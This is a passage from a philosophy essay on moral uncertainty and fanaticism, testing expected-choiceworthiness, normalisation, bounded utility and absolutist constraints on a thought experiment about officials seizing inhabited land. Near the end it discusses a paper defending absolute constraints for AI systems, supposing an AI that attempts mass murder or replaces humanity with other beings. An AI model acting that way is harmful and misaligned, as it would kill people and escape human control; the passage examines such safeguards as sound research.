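A defender of broad normalisation can answer part of this. She does not rescale each choice separately, so a given choice can matter more on one theory than on another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of whether to tell a lie, which may matter little to a utilitarian and a lot to a Kantian. Singer's view could likewise have more influence over charitable donations, and Dudeism over how to spend a free evening. But if nothing matters much on Dudeism, broad normalisation will magnify that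 theory's small differences until they are, on the whole, as large as those on Singer's view.

MacAskill and colleagues give the better answer, which is to normalise only theories whose stakes cannot be compared. We find Baker's verdict obvious because we think we can compare Singer's view with Dudeism, so we should use that comparison instead of normalising their stakes. If we couldn't compare them, there would be no difference in stakes for normalisation to ignore.

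This defence of normalisation seems right to me, but it means that we cannot use normalisation to avoid swamping when the stakes are comparable. Officials who believe that saving a life matters equally on welfarism and on the rights theory already have a common unit, and with Keep and Seize as the only options, their break-even credence is still 0.1 per cent. It would be wishful thinking for them to normalise anyway because they disliked that result.

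### What the people's safety depends on

If the stakes are incomparable and the officials normalise within each choice, the million people's safety depends on what else the officials could do. Replace widens the spread of the rights theory and so makes Seize look minor. An option that is terrible only on welfarism has the opposite effect. For example, suppose the officials could permanently close off a distant region that might otherwise hold 10¹⁵ units of new welfare. This option, Forgo, scores −10¹⁵ on welfarism and 0 on the rights theory, since the beings who would have lived there do not exist yet. Like Replace, it is no better than Share on either theory.

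| Available options | Break-even credence in welfarism for Seize |
|---|---|
| Keep, Seize | 50% |
| Keep, Share, Seize | just over 99.99% |
| Keep, Share, Seize, Replace | about 1% |
| Keep, Share, Seize, Forgo | about 99.99999% |
| Keep, Share, Seize, Replace, Forgo | about 91% |

These figures are for equal range. Equal variance gives nearly the same figures if all the options have the same size. In each of the last four rows, Seize does the same thing to the people and gives the new beings the same extra welfare.

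The shorter menus are artificial, because a real government can always do something monstrous that it has no intention of doing. It can usually also ruin the prospects of an enormous future population. Whether normalisation protects the people on the land then depends on which of these pointless options is worse, each judged by the theory that condemns it, and on whether officials list them. Officials could add Replace to the menu if they wanted the land, or Forgo if they wanted to save the people.

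## Bounding the value of welfare

An upper limit on how much welfare can count would stop V from growing, whatever else the officials could do. The limit could be part of welfarism, so that each extra unit of welfare adds less value than the one before and the total never passes a ceiling. Or it could be part of the decision rule, so that officials respond less and less to extra choiceworthiness, even when a theory assigns an enormous amount of it. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, treats the first as an idea about how good things are and the second as one about how to weigh risks. He notes that we can separate the two only if value has a scale that doesn't depend on how people should choose between gambles. The universal scale that MacAskill and colleagues defend would be such a scale.

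### A ceiling inside welfarism

With many goods, each additional unit adds less value for the person who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty says it would be quite reasonable to prefer a sure million dollars to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a blank cheque. A welfarist might think the same of happy lives, so that the trillionth happy being adds far less value than the first.

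Suppose the officials have 90 per cent credence in the rights theory and 10 per cent in welfarism. They think that welfarism, if true, probably has a ceiling of a million units, so they give 9 per cent to this capped version and only 1 per cent to the uncapped one:

| Theory | Credence | Value of Seize | Contribution to the expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights theory | 90% | −10⁹ | −9 × 10⁸ |
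| Capped welfarism | 9% | at most 10⁶ | at most 9 × 10⁴ |
| Uncapped welfarism | 1% | 10¹² | 10¹⁰ |

Seize comes out about 9 billion units ahead because the uncapped version of welfarism still has a trillion units at stake. Keep would come out ahead only if the officials were more than 99.1 per cent sure that welfarism, if true, has the ceiling. If V were 10¹⁵, they would have to be more than 99.999 per cent sure.

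In defence of the uncapped version, Baker quotes Bradley Monton, who points out that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that each added orphan's well-being matters as much as that of the others. An extra thousand dollars means little to a rich woman because she has already met her most urgent needs, but the next orphan has received none of the benefits that went to the others.

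Someone could accept Monton's point about orphans, who already exist and need help, and still think that creating happy beings has diminishing value. But officials who are 90 per cent sure of the rights theory could then reject Seize only if they were almost certain that the point does not extend to new beings, because a credence of 0.1 per cent that it does would be enough to support Seize.

Baker also considers an argument that would rule out every uncapped theory at once. Perhaps the amounts of choiceworthiness in a moral theory are the utilities that people should adopt according to that theory. If so, and if rationality requires everyone's utilities to have a limit, no credible moral theory could lack one. Vann McGee gave an argument for this requirement. The forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes a version in which a casino with unlimited utility to hand out offers an infinite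 series of bets. Each bet is worth taking on its own, but anyone who takes them all is sure to lose overall. Baker replies that it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last. McGee's argument might persuade the officials to lower their credence in uncapped welfarism, but it is hard to see how it could lower it to one in a billion, roughly the level they would need if V were 10¹⁸.

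It would not help to deny that the theories have a common unit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, get a similar result without comparing stakes at all. They assume that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility and that the official's own preferences do too. They also assume that she agrees with her theories whenever they all agree: if every theory in which she has some credence says that A is at least as good as B, and one says it is better, she prefers A. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that her utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions:

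u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Every weight is above zero, so if one theory's utilities have no upper limit, neither do hers, provided that no other theory counts the same gains as bad without limit. The rights theory does not, because D stays at 10⁹ however happy the new beings are. The theorem does not determine the weights, and officials could give welfarism a very small one. But once they have chosen it, a large enough V will outweigh the killing.

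### A ceiling in the decision rule

The second proposal accepts that welfarism may be uncapped and changes how officials respond to it. In decision theory, a person's utilities reflect her attitude to risk as well as how good she thinks the outcomes are. Someone who takes a sure $49 over an even chance of $100 may agree that $100 is about twice as much money, but its utility to her is less than twice as great. Baker applies this to morality. The officials would first convert each theory's choiceworthiness scores into utilities and then maximise expected utility. He illustrates this with the function

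U(x) = 100 × tanh(x/100)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Small scores hardly change: a score of 10 becomes 9.97. A score of 100 becomes about 76, and a score of 1,000 is already within a millionth of the ceiling of 100. Negative scores level off at −100 in the same way.

In the first of Baker's cases, someone is 99.999 per cent sure of a moderate theory and has a credence of 0.001 per cent in a fanatical one:

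| Option | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 5 | about 10 | about 9.97 |
| Second | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 | about 5 |

MEC recommends the second option because of a theory she is almost certain is false. The bounded function reduces the million to 100, which adds only 0.001 once she multiplies it by her credence, so she should choose the first option. This would hold even if the fanatical theory's million were infinite.

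His second case has large stakes on both theories, and she has 49 per cent credence in one and 51 per cent in the other:

| Option | Theory 1 (49%) | Theory 2 (51%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100,000 | 0 | 49,000 | 49 |
| Second | 0 | 10,000 | 5,100 | 51 |

Ten times as much is at stake on theory 1, and the two theories are almost equally likely, so it seems clear that she should choose the first option. But under the ceiling, 10,000 and 100,000 both become 100, so the second option comes out ahead only because theory 2 is slightly more likely. A higher ceiling would correct this case, but Baker points out that the same problem would arise with larger stakes close to the new ceiling.

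A bounded rule avoids Harsanyi's theorem only by sometimes contradicting every theory the person believes might be true. Suppose an official is certain of uncapped welfarism and can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a trillion. Welfarism strongly favours the gamble. With Baker's function, the gamble has an expected utility of 99.9 and the certain option has one of almost exactly 100, so under this rule she should save the 1,000.

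### The land case with a bounded rule

In the land case, both theories' stakes are far beyond the point where the curve levels off. The gain of 10¹² becomes 100 and the loss of 10⁹ becomes −100, so if p is the officials' credence in welfarism:

EU(Seize) = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This is above zero only if p is above one half, so the more probable theory determines the choice, even if V were 10¹⁸. Normalisation gave the same result with these two options, but the officials could reverse it by adding pointless options. Here, adding Replace doesn't change the result, because each option's utility depends only on its own scores.

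The people are even safer if Share is available. Share gives the new beings 999.9 billion units, whose utility is already almost at the ceiling, so taking the people's land as well would add almost none. Only officials who were almost certain of welfarism would kill the people to take it. This remains true if the people hold a tenth of all resources, or if the new beings could get a thousand times more welfare from the land, even though either change cuts the break-even credence to about 1 per cent under MEC.

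All this depends on how high the ceiling is, and 100 is very low when a single killing scores −1,000. If we keep the shape of Baker's curve and raise the ceiling, the break-even credence for Seize over Keep falls:

| Ceiling on utility | V = 10¹² | V = 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 10⁹ | 43% | 43% |
| 10¹⁰ | 9% | 9% |
| 10¹¹ | 1% | 1% |
| 10¹² | 0.13% | 0.1% |

With any given ceiling, the break-even credence cannot fall below a certain level, however large V becomes. This improves on MEC, under which the break-even credence falls towards zero as V grows. But a ceiling above about 10¹¹ would not protect the people from officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism, and neither the rights theory nor welfarism determines where the ceiling should be.

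### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every way of valuing gambles has some very unattractive feature, so a rule that avoided both swamping and the odd results of a ceiling would have some other flaw. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with probability 0.999. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10 to the power of 50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the ticket holder will almost certainly die that night.

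There are three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory endorses trading the sure year for the last ticket. More generally, for any sure good and any probability above zero, it says that some large enough finite good at that probability would be better. Most philosophers call this fanaticism.
- A timid theory rejects at least one swap. At some point, no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
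- A non-transitive theory says that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

MEC is reckless for anyone with some credence in uncapped welfarism, but a ceiling on value or utility makes a theory timid. The official who saved 1,000 people instead of taking a 99.9 per cent chance of saving a trillion was being timid.

Recklessness has problems beyond swamping. Given modest further assumptions, a reckless person must think some gambles are better than any outcome those gambles could have. She must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a utopia and are nearly certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. If these descendants were reckless, they would probably still devote almost all their resources to seeking an infinite payoff. Beckstead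 and Thomas leave non-transitivity largely to others. They are not inclined to accept it, but they think the problems with the alternatives are a fair reason to become more confident in it.

### What a ceiling costs

Near an upper limit, timid theories are extremely averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion extra years of happy life would bring someone very close to the limit. She must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives her 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On a timid theory, she should choose the first toss, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the years the second toss would add.

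A ceiling can also leave everyone with worse prospects. Suppose there are two options for helping 1,000 people. The first gives one unit of welfare to one of them, chosen at random. The second has a one in 1,000 chance of giving all of them 1.1 units each, and otherwise gives them nothing. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way and would get more from the second option. But with Baker's function, the first has an expected utility of about 1 and the second only 0.1. A talk at the Australian National University presented a general version of this problem for anyone who combines bounded utilities with a view like total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is a sum.

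Another problem is that distant events can affect what people ought to do here. If value has an upper limit and remote galaxies have long been full of happy beings, the world may already be close to the limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have only trivial value, which Beckstead and Thomas find implausible. They use this to argue for recklessness, although Russell shows that the general principle behind their argument conflicts with a core principle of decision theory.

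The land case has the same problem. Setting Keep at zero made no difference under MEC, but the starting point matters under a bounded rule. If the officials count all the welfare in the universe and find that it already exceeds the ceiling, Seize adds nothing according to welfarism and the people are safe. It seems absurd that their lives should depend on how much welfare there is in other galaxies. The officials can avoid this by setting zero at Keep, but they need a reason for starting there.

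The lower limit is a worse problem than the upper limit for a believer in rights. Timid theories imply too much caution about very good outcomes and too much willingness to gamble with very bad ones, and Beckstead and Thomas consider the second implication less plausible. For officials who are certain of the rights theory and use a ceiling of 10⁹ and a floor of −10⁹, a million killings have a utility of about −760 million. Killing all eight billion people alive reaches the floor, which is only about 30 per cent worse. So the officials should prefer a 76 per cent chance of killing everyone to killing a million people for certain.

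Moving the limits out to 10¹¹ makes this less extreme, but the officials would still accept almost a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, or nearly 80 million expected deaths, to avoid killing a million. At those limits, a credence of just over 1 per cent in welfarism is also enough to favour Seize. The officials can get more protection against welfarism only by becoming less sensitive to how many people they kill.

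The limits need not be symmetrical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a way to model absolute constraints by capping only the benefits of an act, at a level below the disvalue of violating the constraint. Officials who capped gains but not losses would avoid gambling with people's lives in this way. But they would have no defence against a theory on which not creating the new beings was an enormous loss.

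A ceiling on the value of welfare also doesn't stop long shots from being favored. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that the past was just as good but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Its citizens can choose an action that modestly benefits everyone alive if the past was good, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose the second action, even though there is almost certainly no conspiracy and nobody will benefit.

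### Uncertainty about the rule itself

Officials who take these drawbacks seriously should not be certain that a bounded rule is right. Baker argues that this uncertainty lets swamping recur in the choice between decision rules. Someone unsure both of her moral theory and whether to be averse to moral risk has to choose between such rules, and the stakes may be much higher under one than under the other.

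In his first case, MEC scores the two options 10 and 15, and the bounded rule scores them 9.97 and 5. Raising the fanatical theory's stakes raises MEC's score for the second option but barely changes the bounded rule's. In the land case, if officials have a 1 per cent credence in welfarism, MEC gives Seize a score of about 9 billion, and the bounded rule with a ceiling of 100 gives it −98. If the officials put both scores on one scale and weighted them by their credence in each rule, a credence in MEC of about one in 90 million would be enough to favour Seize. With a ceiling of 10⁹, they would need a credence of about 8 per cent, but only one in 13,000 if V rose to 10¹⁵.

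Baker does not claim that the officials should make this calculation. There is no agreed theory of how to choose between decision rules, and the scores of different rules may be as hard to compare as the stakes of different moral theories. But a defender of the bounded rule is in effect telling people to ignore MEC, and needs to explain why. MacAskill and several co-authors made a similar argument in 2021 about two other decision theories, one that considers only what an act would cause and one that also considers what it would be evidence for. They argued that when much more is at stake on the second theory, a person should sometimes follow it even if she thinks the first is considerably more likely to be correct.

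The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that the reckless view does win in this way. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that value has an upper limit, and compare three prizes:

- 50,000 units of value, if there is a limit
- 10 billion units, if there is no limit
- one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of infinite value, if there is no limit

The second prize seems better than the first. If there is no limit, the third is better than the second, since any chance of infinite value has infinite expected value. By transitivity, the third is better than the first. The essay concludes that people who are unsure should mostly act as fanatics, even if they think fanaticism is very unlikely to be true.

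A defender of the bounded rule would reject the first step. Baker's function gives both 50,000 and 10 billion units a utility of almost exactly 100, so the first two prizes are equally good. Bentham's Bulldog considers it a serious drawback to deny that the second is better, and most people would probably agree. But Baker identified the same drawback in his high-stakes case, and someone who has already accepted it there has no new reason to abandon the rule.

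Michael O'Connor, commenting on the essay, objected that value cannot be counted like apples, and that even if it could, different theories need not measure it on the same scale. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs no common unit, only some outcome on one view that is clearly better than some outcome on the other. This is a weaker requirement, but it still involves comparing theories. The essay expresses doubt that a similar argument could show that deontology matters more than consequentialism, because the two value fundamentally different things. If that is right, the argument may not apply to a conflict between welfarism and rights. It remains a problem for officials who accept a common unit and rely on a bounded rule to protect people.

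One way to block the threat is to hold that doubts about decision theory, unlike doubts about morality, don't affect what anyone ought to do. Baker calls this hard externalism about decision theory. On this view, if a bounded rule is true, officials ought to follow it however much credence they have in MEC, and there is no further rule for hedging between the two.

It is not obvious why doubt about decision rules should be treated differently from doubt about moral theories. MEC's defenders say that we don't know which moral theory is true and have to act on our uncertain beliefs, and the same seems to apply to decision rules. But hedging has to stop somewhere, since a rule for choosing between rules would itself be open to doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weatherson thinks this regress defeats any attempt to find rational principles for moral uncertainty.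 Sepielli answers that it may still be better to take account of more of our doubts, even if we can never take account of them all. Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rival rules eventually agree on a ranking as we move up the levels. The officials could stop at that point, but the rules would not necessarily agree on Keep.

Externalism does not guarantee protection for the people on the land either. It protects them only if the true decision rule has a low enough ceiling. If the true rule is MEC, officials with a 1 per cent credence in welfarism ought to seize the land, even if they are almost certain that the bounded rule is correct.

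## Giving constraints lexical priority

A ceiling protects people by limiting how much welfare can count. A believer in rights could instead leave welfare unlimited and hold that no amount of it outweighs the constraint against killing. No finite value of D achieves this, because a large enough V will always bring the break-even credence back down. Even if each killing counted as a billion times as bad as a death the officials allow, a V of 10¹⁸ would return the break-even credence to 0.1 per cent.

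Lexical priority removes the break-even credence. The officials compare their options on one consideration first and use the others only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first letters match.

### Infinite wrongs and two-part scores

The simplest way to give the constraint priority is to make the disvalue of breaking it infinite. Suppose the officials divide their credence between welfarism and an absolutist theory, on which no amount of good can justify killing the innocent. If p is their credence in welfarism:

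EC(Seize) = p × 10¹² − (1 − p) × ∞ = −∞

This holds for every p below 1. Unfortunately, a billionth of infinity is still infinite, so a one-in-a-billion risk of killing one person is as bad in expectation as killing a million people for certain. Officials who keep governing the territory can never be sure that they won't kill an innocent person, perhaps in a botched police raid. The expected choiceworthiness of Keep is therefore also minus infinity, and MEC gives them no reason to prefer it to Seize.

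A two-part score avoids this problem. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on uncertainty describes, the first number is −1 if an act breaks an absolute constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and the second number measures everything else. The option with the higher first number is better, whatever the second numbers are. Under uncertainty, the officials work out the expected value of each number separately. If the first number instead counts killings, the score also reflects how many people die:

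| Theory | Keep | Seize |
|---|---|---|
| Welfarism | (0, 0) | (0, 10¹²) |
| Absolutist theory | (0, 0) | (−10⁶, 0) |

Suppose the officials are 99.9999 per cent sure of welfarism and have a one-in-a-million credence in the absolutist theory. The expected score of Seize is then (−1, about 10¹²), and that of Keep is (0, 0). Keep has the higher first number, so they should leave the people alone. This holds even if V is 10¹⁰⁰, and at any credence in the absolutist theory above zero.

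Lee-Stronach (2018) explains in *Morality Under Risk* that two-part scores violate Continuity, an axiom of standard decision theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be a trillion units of welfare with nobody killed, B be no change, and C be the killing of an innocent person. With two-part scores, every such gamble is worse than B because it carries some chance of the killing.

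This remedy protects the people on the land better than any other considered so far. But it lets the absolutist theory swamp the others, and that can harm people too. If the officials could stop a plague from killing eight billion people only by killing one innocent person, they would have to let the eight billion die, even though they are almost certain this would be a terrible mistake.

They would also have to obey every other absolute constraint in which they have any credence. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives examples of philosophers who have defended such constraints. Kant held that people must always keep their promises, Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit, and Nozick apparently held that it is always wrong to violate a person's rights against coercion. If taxation is coercion of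 this kind, a one-in-a-million credence in Nozick's view would stop the government from taxing anyone, whatever the money would pay for.

### When a rival theory is absolute too

The officials should probably also have some credence in a theory on which Seize is infinitely good, for instance because the new beings might live happily forever. The expected choiceworthiness of Seize then includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, so it is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues had this difficulty in mind when they said that accepting fanatical conclusions breaks MEC. It is a form of infinitarian paralysis, in which infinite values leave a rule unable to rank anyone's options. The expected choiceworthiness stays undefined even if the officials are far more confident in one of the two theories, because 99 per cent of infinity is no larger than a billionth of it.

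Two-part scores still let the officials rank their options, but the ranking depends on which theories' stakes count in the first number. Suppose the officials have 97 per cent credence in the original rights theory, with its threshold of a thousand lives, 1 per cent in the absolutist theory, and 2 per cent in a theory on which creating the new beings is an absolute duty. If each absolute theory counts one violation, the expected first number is −0.01 for Seize and −0.02 for Keep. Seize therefore ranks higher, and the officials should kill the people, although they are 98 per cent sure that killing them would be gravely wrong. The rights theory has no influence because its stakes appear only in the second number.

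An absolute duty to create happy beings is much harder to believe in than an absolute constraint against killing, so weighing the two would usually favour the people on the land. Although welfare can no longer override their rights, the duty still might if the first number counts individual victims. Suppose the land could support a billion new beings, and the duty is owed to each of them. Keep would then violate the duty a billion times, while Seize would violate the constraint a million times, so the officials should choose Seize if their credence in the duty is more than a thousandth of their credence in the constraint.

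### The slightest chance of a violation

Officials who are certain of the absolutist theory also face a problem, because they are rarely certain whether an act will kill anyone. Suppose Share involves building on the unclaimed land, so its chance of accidentally killing an innocent person is one in a billion higher than Keep's. With two-part scores, the officials must choose Keep and give up 999.9 billion units of welfare. Few absolutists would accept this, since they think it is permissible to drive a friend to the airport even though the driver might hit a pedestrian.

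The score always permits at least one option, because the officials can choose whichever has the lowest expected number of violations, whereas a flat ban on any risk would probably forbid them all. But minimising violations whatever else is lost gives enormous importance to tiny differences in risk. The precautionary principle faces a similar problem when it is interpreted, as some philosophers do, as an instruction to maximise lexical utilities. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that any such model allows cyclic choices, leads to paralysis, or gives extreme implications to the smallest possible difference in value.

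The absolutist could go to the other extreme and say that a constraint applies only when a violation is certain. Huemer objects that almost nothing is certain, so the constraint would almost never apply. The officials could get around it by giving each person on the land one chance in a billion of escaping.

She might instead say that only intentional killing is absolutely wrong. The officials could then build on the unclaimed land, since they would not intend any accident. Huemer grants that this might work if people can be certain of their own conscious intentions. But someone who intentionally kills a person may still be unsure whether that person is innocent. A similar doubt arises in the land case, where the officials know exactly what they intend to do to the people there and are unsure only whether an absolute constraint forbids it.

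### A threshold for risk

The natural compromise is to apply the constraint whenever the probability of breaking it is above some threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to this with a case about two skiers on different slopes. Each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people unless a rifleman shoots him first. The rifleman's moral theory tells him to kill the skiers if they are murderers and absolutely forbids it if they don't know what they are doing. He thinks each skier is probably a murderer.

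Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. The rifleman may shoot the first skier, since 6 per cent is below the threshold, and he may shoot the second for the same reason. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.94 × 0.94) = 11.64 per cent

so he may not shoot both. If he judged each shot separately, he could shoot both skiers after all, but only if he used two bullets. A single bullet that killed both would be one act with an 11.64 per cent risk, and the theory would forbid it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

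An absolutist might reply that the first shot uses up most of the permitted risk, so the second is wrong for someone who has already fired the first. Huemer answers with the example of criminal trials. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is at most one in 10,000, which seems very cautious. If every defendant had exactly that chance, the total risk of punishing an innocent person would pass 10 per cent after about 1,050 convictions. Under a limit on total risk, any large country would have to stop punishing criminals. If the limit instead applied only to the risks that each juror had personally taken, the evidence needed to convict someone would depend on the jurors' previous jury service.

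Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the threshold to the risk of violating each person's rights separately, rather than to the overall risk of violating someone's. Each skier faces only a 6 per cent risk of wrongful death, so the rifleman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. Courts can also continue to work, because they are unlikely to punish any particular innocent person, even though they are certain to punish some.

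The original problem returns if two acts each carry a 6 per cent risk of violating the same person's rights. Huemer also describes a soldier in a just war who could end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
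| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are all non-combatants (10% chance) or all combatants (90% chance) | 10% | 50 |
| Have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If the maximum permitted risk to each person is 10 per cent, the soldier may not shoot the brother, but he may destroy a city. Almost everyone would consider destroying the city worse.

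The same loophole leaves the people on the land without reliable protection. If the officials name the territory they will seize, everyone there faces certain death, which the constraint forbids. But if they let a machine choose at random among twenty territories of a million people each and carry out the killing at once, a million people will still die, even though nobody faces more than a 5 per cent risk when the officials start the machine.

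Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, keeps lexical priority but ignores very small probabilities. In his thesis, he justifies ignoring them on the grounds that human reasoning is limited, so people who try to account for every tiny risk may do worse at respecting their highest priorities than people who ignore some. He admits that more capable agents might be able to handle tiny probabilities, in which case the problem would return.

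### A finite substitute for infinity

Huemer's own solution is to give every moral reason a finite weight. If the reason against an act that is certain to kill has weight W, the reason against an act that kills with probability p has weight p × W. This avoids the difficulties about risk, but it makes the officials' D finite, so a large enough V can outweigh it.

The constraint may be able to stay absolute without infinite weights. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn consider the choice between saving a life and preventing any number of minor ailments. If a life is infinitely more important, no number of ailments can outweigh even the slightest risk to it, which they think is untenable. Putting an upper limit on the total value of preventing ailments seems more promising.

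Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory, and D. Black takes a similar approach in *Absolute Prohibitions Under Risk* (2020). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the idea with two numbers. The utility of saving lives never exceeds 100, however many people survive, while killing an innocent person has a utility of −1,000. No number of lives can then justify a certain killing. If p is the probability of killing someone, the act can be permissible only if

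100 − 1,000 × p > 0

which means that p must be below 10 per cent. For smaller benefits, the limit is lower. An act whose benefits have a utility of 20 may carry at most a 2 per cent risk.

This gives sensible answers about driving to the airport and building on empty land, but it has the drawbacks of any ceiling on utility and doesn't entirely solve the problem of the skiers. Suppose that saving ten people has a utility of 70 and saving twenty has a utility of 91, since the benefits level off. Each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, so shooting one has an expected utility of 70 − 60 = 10. Shooting both has an expected utility of 91 − 120 = −29. If the rifleman considers both skiers together, he should shoot one and let the other kill ten people, even though he would be right to shoot either skier if the other weren't there.

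Lee-Stronach finds the same trouble in a case about charity. A donor with $1,000 can fund mosquito nets that have a 1 per cent chance of saving a life, or aspirin that will certainly cure many headaches. Saving a life is worth 10, and curing headaches can never be worth more than 10 in total. The nets have an expected value of 0.1 and the aspirin is worth about 5, so the donor buys aspirin. The donor then receives another $1,000. If the headaches already cured count towards the limit, more aspirin adds only about 0.001 and the donor should buy nets. If they don't count, the donor should buy aspirin again.

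Neither ignoring past benefits nor counting them works as a general rule. If we always ignored them, a donor could do more good by paying in monthly instalments than all at once, even if the charity cured the same headaches either way. If we always counted them, and what matters is the state of the world, the value of curing a headache today would depend on how many headaches people had cured throughout history.

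Suppose the officials plan a hundred projects, each with a 5 per cent risk of killing one inhabitant and benefits close to the limit of 100. If they judge each project separately, its expected utility is about 50, so they should go ahead with all of them. If they judge the projects as one programme, the benefits are still at most 100, but the expected number of killings is five, so the expected utility is about −4,900. An absolute constraint offers little protection if officials can avoid it by splitting a dangerous plan into parts.

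### Adding credence in unlimited welfarism

The finite substitute shows how an absolutist can deal with factual risk. It does not address the risk that even a small credence in welfarism could override rights when the welfare stakes are vast, because the limit on benefits is part of the rights theory and welfarism does not share it.

Suppose the officials replace the rights theory with one that counts each killing as −1,000 and caps the total value of benefits at 100. If they are certain of this theory, they will never seize the land, however much anyone would gain. But a million killings still come to −10⁹, and welfarism still gives Seize a value of 10¹², so the break-even credence is still 1/1001. The new theory is absolutist, but under MEC it is as easy to swamp as a theory with a threshold of a thousand lives.

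If an absolutist represents her theory with infinite or two-part scores, a credence of one in a million in it can decide every choice in which it applies. But if she uses limited benefits and finite wrongs, even a credence of 99 per cent may not be enough to save anyone. On either representation, someone certain of the theory would refuse to kill, whatever the benefit. The two differ in how they treat risk, so the absolutist could choose between them based on her view of risky acts. If she thinks some benefit could justify a small risk of killing, she should prefer the finite version, which gives the people on the land less protection from welfarism.

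The officials could also apply the limit to gains under every theory, including welfarism. Seize would then gain at most 100 units on welfarism and lose a billion on the rights theory, so the break-even credence in welfarism would be about 99.99999 per cent. But this protects the people only if Seize counts as a gain on welfarism, rather than Keep as a loss.

### Priority in the decision rule

Limiting gains under every theory changes the decision rule. The officials could change it more directly by refusing to kill innocent people whatever their credences. This differs from giving constraints priority within a theory, most clearly when the officials are certain of welfarism. They then have no credence in any theory that contains a constraint, so two-part scores recommend Seize, while a decision rule that forbids killing still recommends Keep.

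The officials might adopt such a rule because people who conclude that they should commit an atrocity have usually made a mistake. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) uses this argument to defend training AI systems with absolute constraints. An AI system that attempts mass murder might have correctly worked out that this maximises expected value, but it is more likely to be severely misaligned. The constraints guard against such errors.

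Whether this justifies a guardrail for officials depends on how the harm from their mistakes compares with the gain from being right. Suppose officials conclude on 1,000 occasions that they should seize inhabited land, but the new beings turn out to exist in only one case. In each of the other 999, the officials kill a million people without any benefit. If they have a credence of 1 per cent in welfarism, a rule against acting on that conclusion would prevent expected wrongs of about 990 billion units and give up an expected gain of about 10 billion. Under MEC, officials should then adopt the rule. But if the one success were worth 10¹⁵ units, the rule would give up an expected gain of about 10 trillion, and under MEC they should reject it.

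Barrington's argument for the guardrail is strongest when mistakes can destroy as much value as successes create. If each of the 999 mistakes also deprived humanity of a future as valuable as that of the new beings, even officials certain of welfarism should adopt the guardrail, however large V was. But the argument does not show that rights outrank welfare, and officials who could eliminate almost all their errors would no longer have this reason to keep the guardrail.

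Barrington also says that absolute constraints could stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe for the sake of very valuable results. For example, the system might replace humanity with a far bigger population of other beings. This benefit of constraints doesn't depend on any error. But a welfarist might deny that the replacement would be a catastrophe, so the argument needs an independent reason to protect the humans.

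A believer in rights might defend this priority by appealing to what governments owe the people they put at risk. Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. The people on the land could make a similar demand about moral risk. They gain nothing from a practice of killing people whenever officials think there is a small chance that doing so is justified, so officials have no right to gamble with their lives.

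This seems a better justification than the appeal to error, since it doesn't weaken as V grows. But it is a moral principle that a welfarist would reject. If the officials treat it as one more theory to weigh under MEC, welfarism can swamp it too. To prevent swamping, the principle has to limit when officials may use MEC, which means rejecting premise 1 for decisions of this kind. MacAskill and Ord would presumably ask why this principle is exempt from doubt when other moral principles are not.

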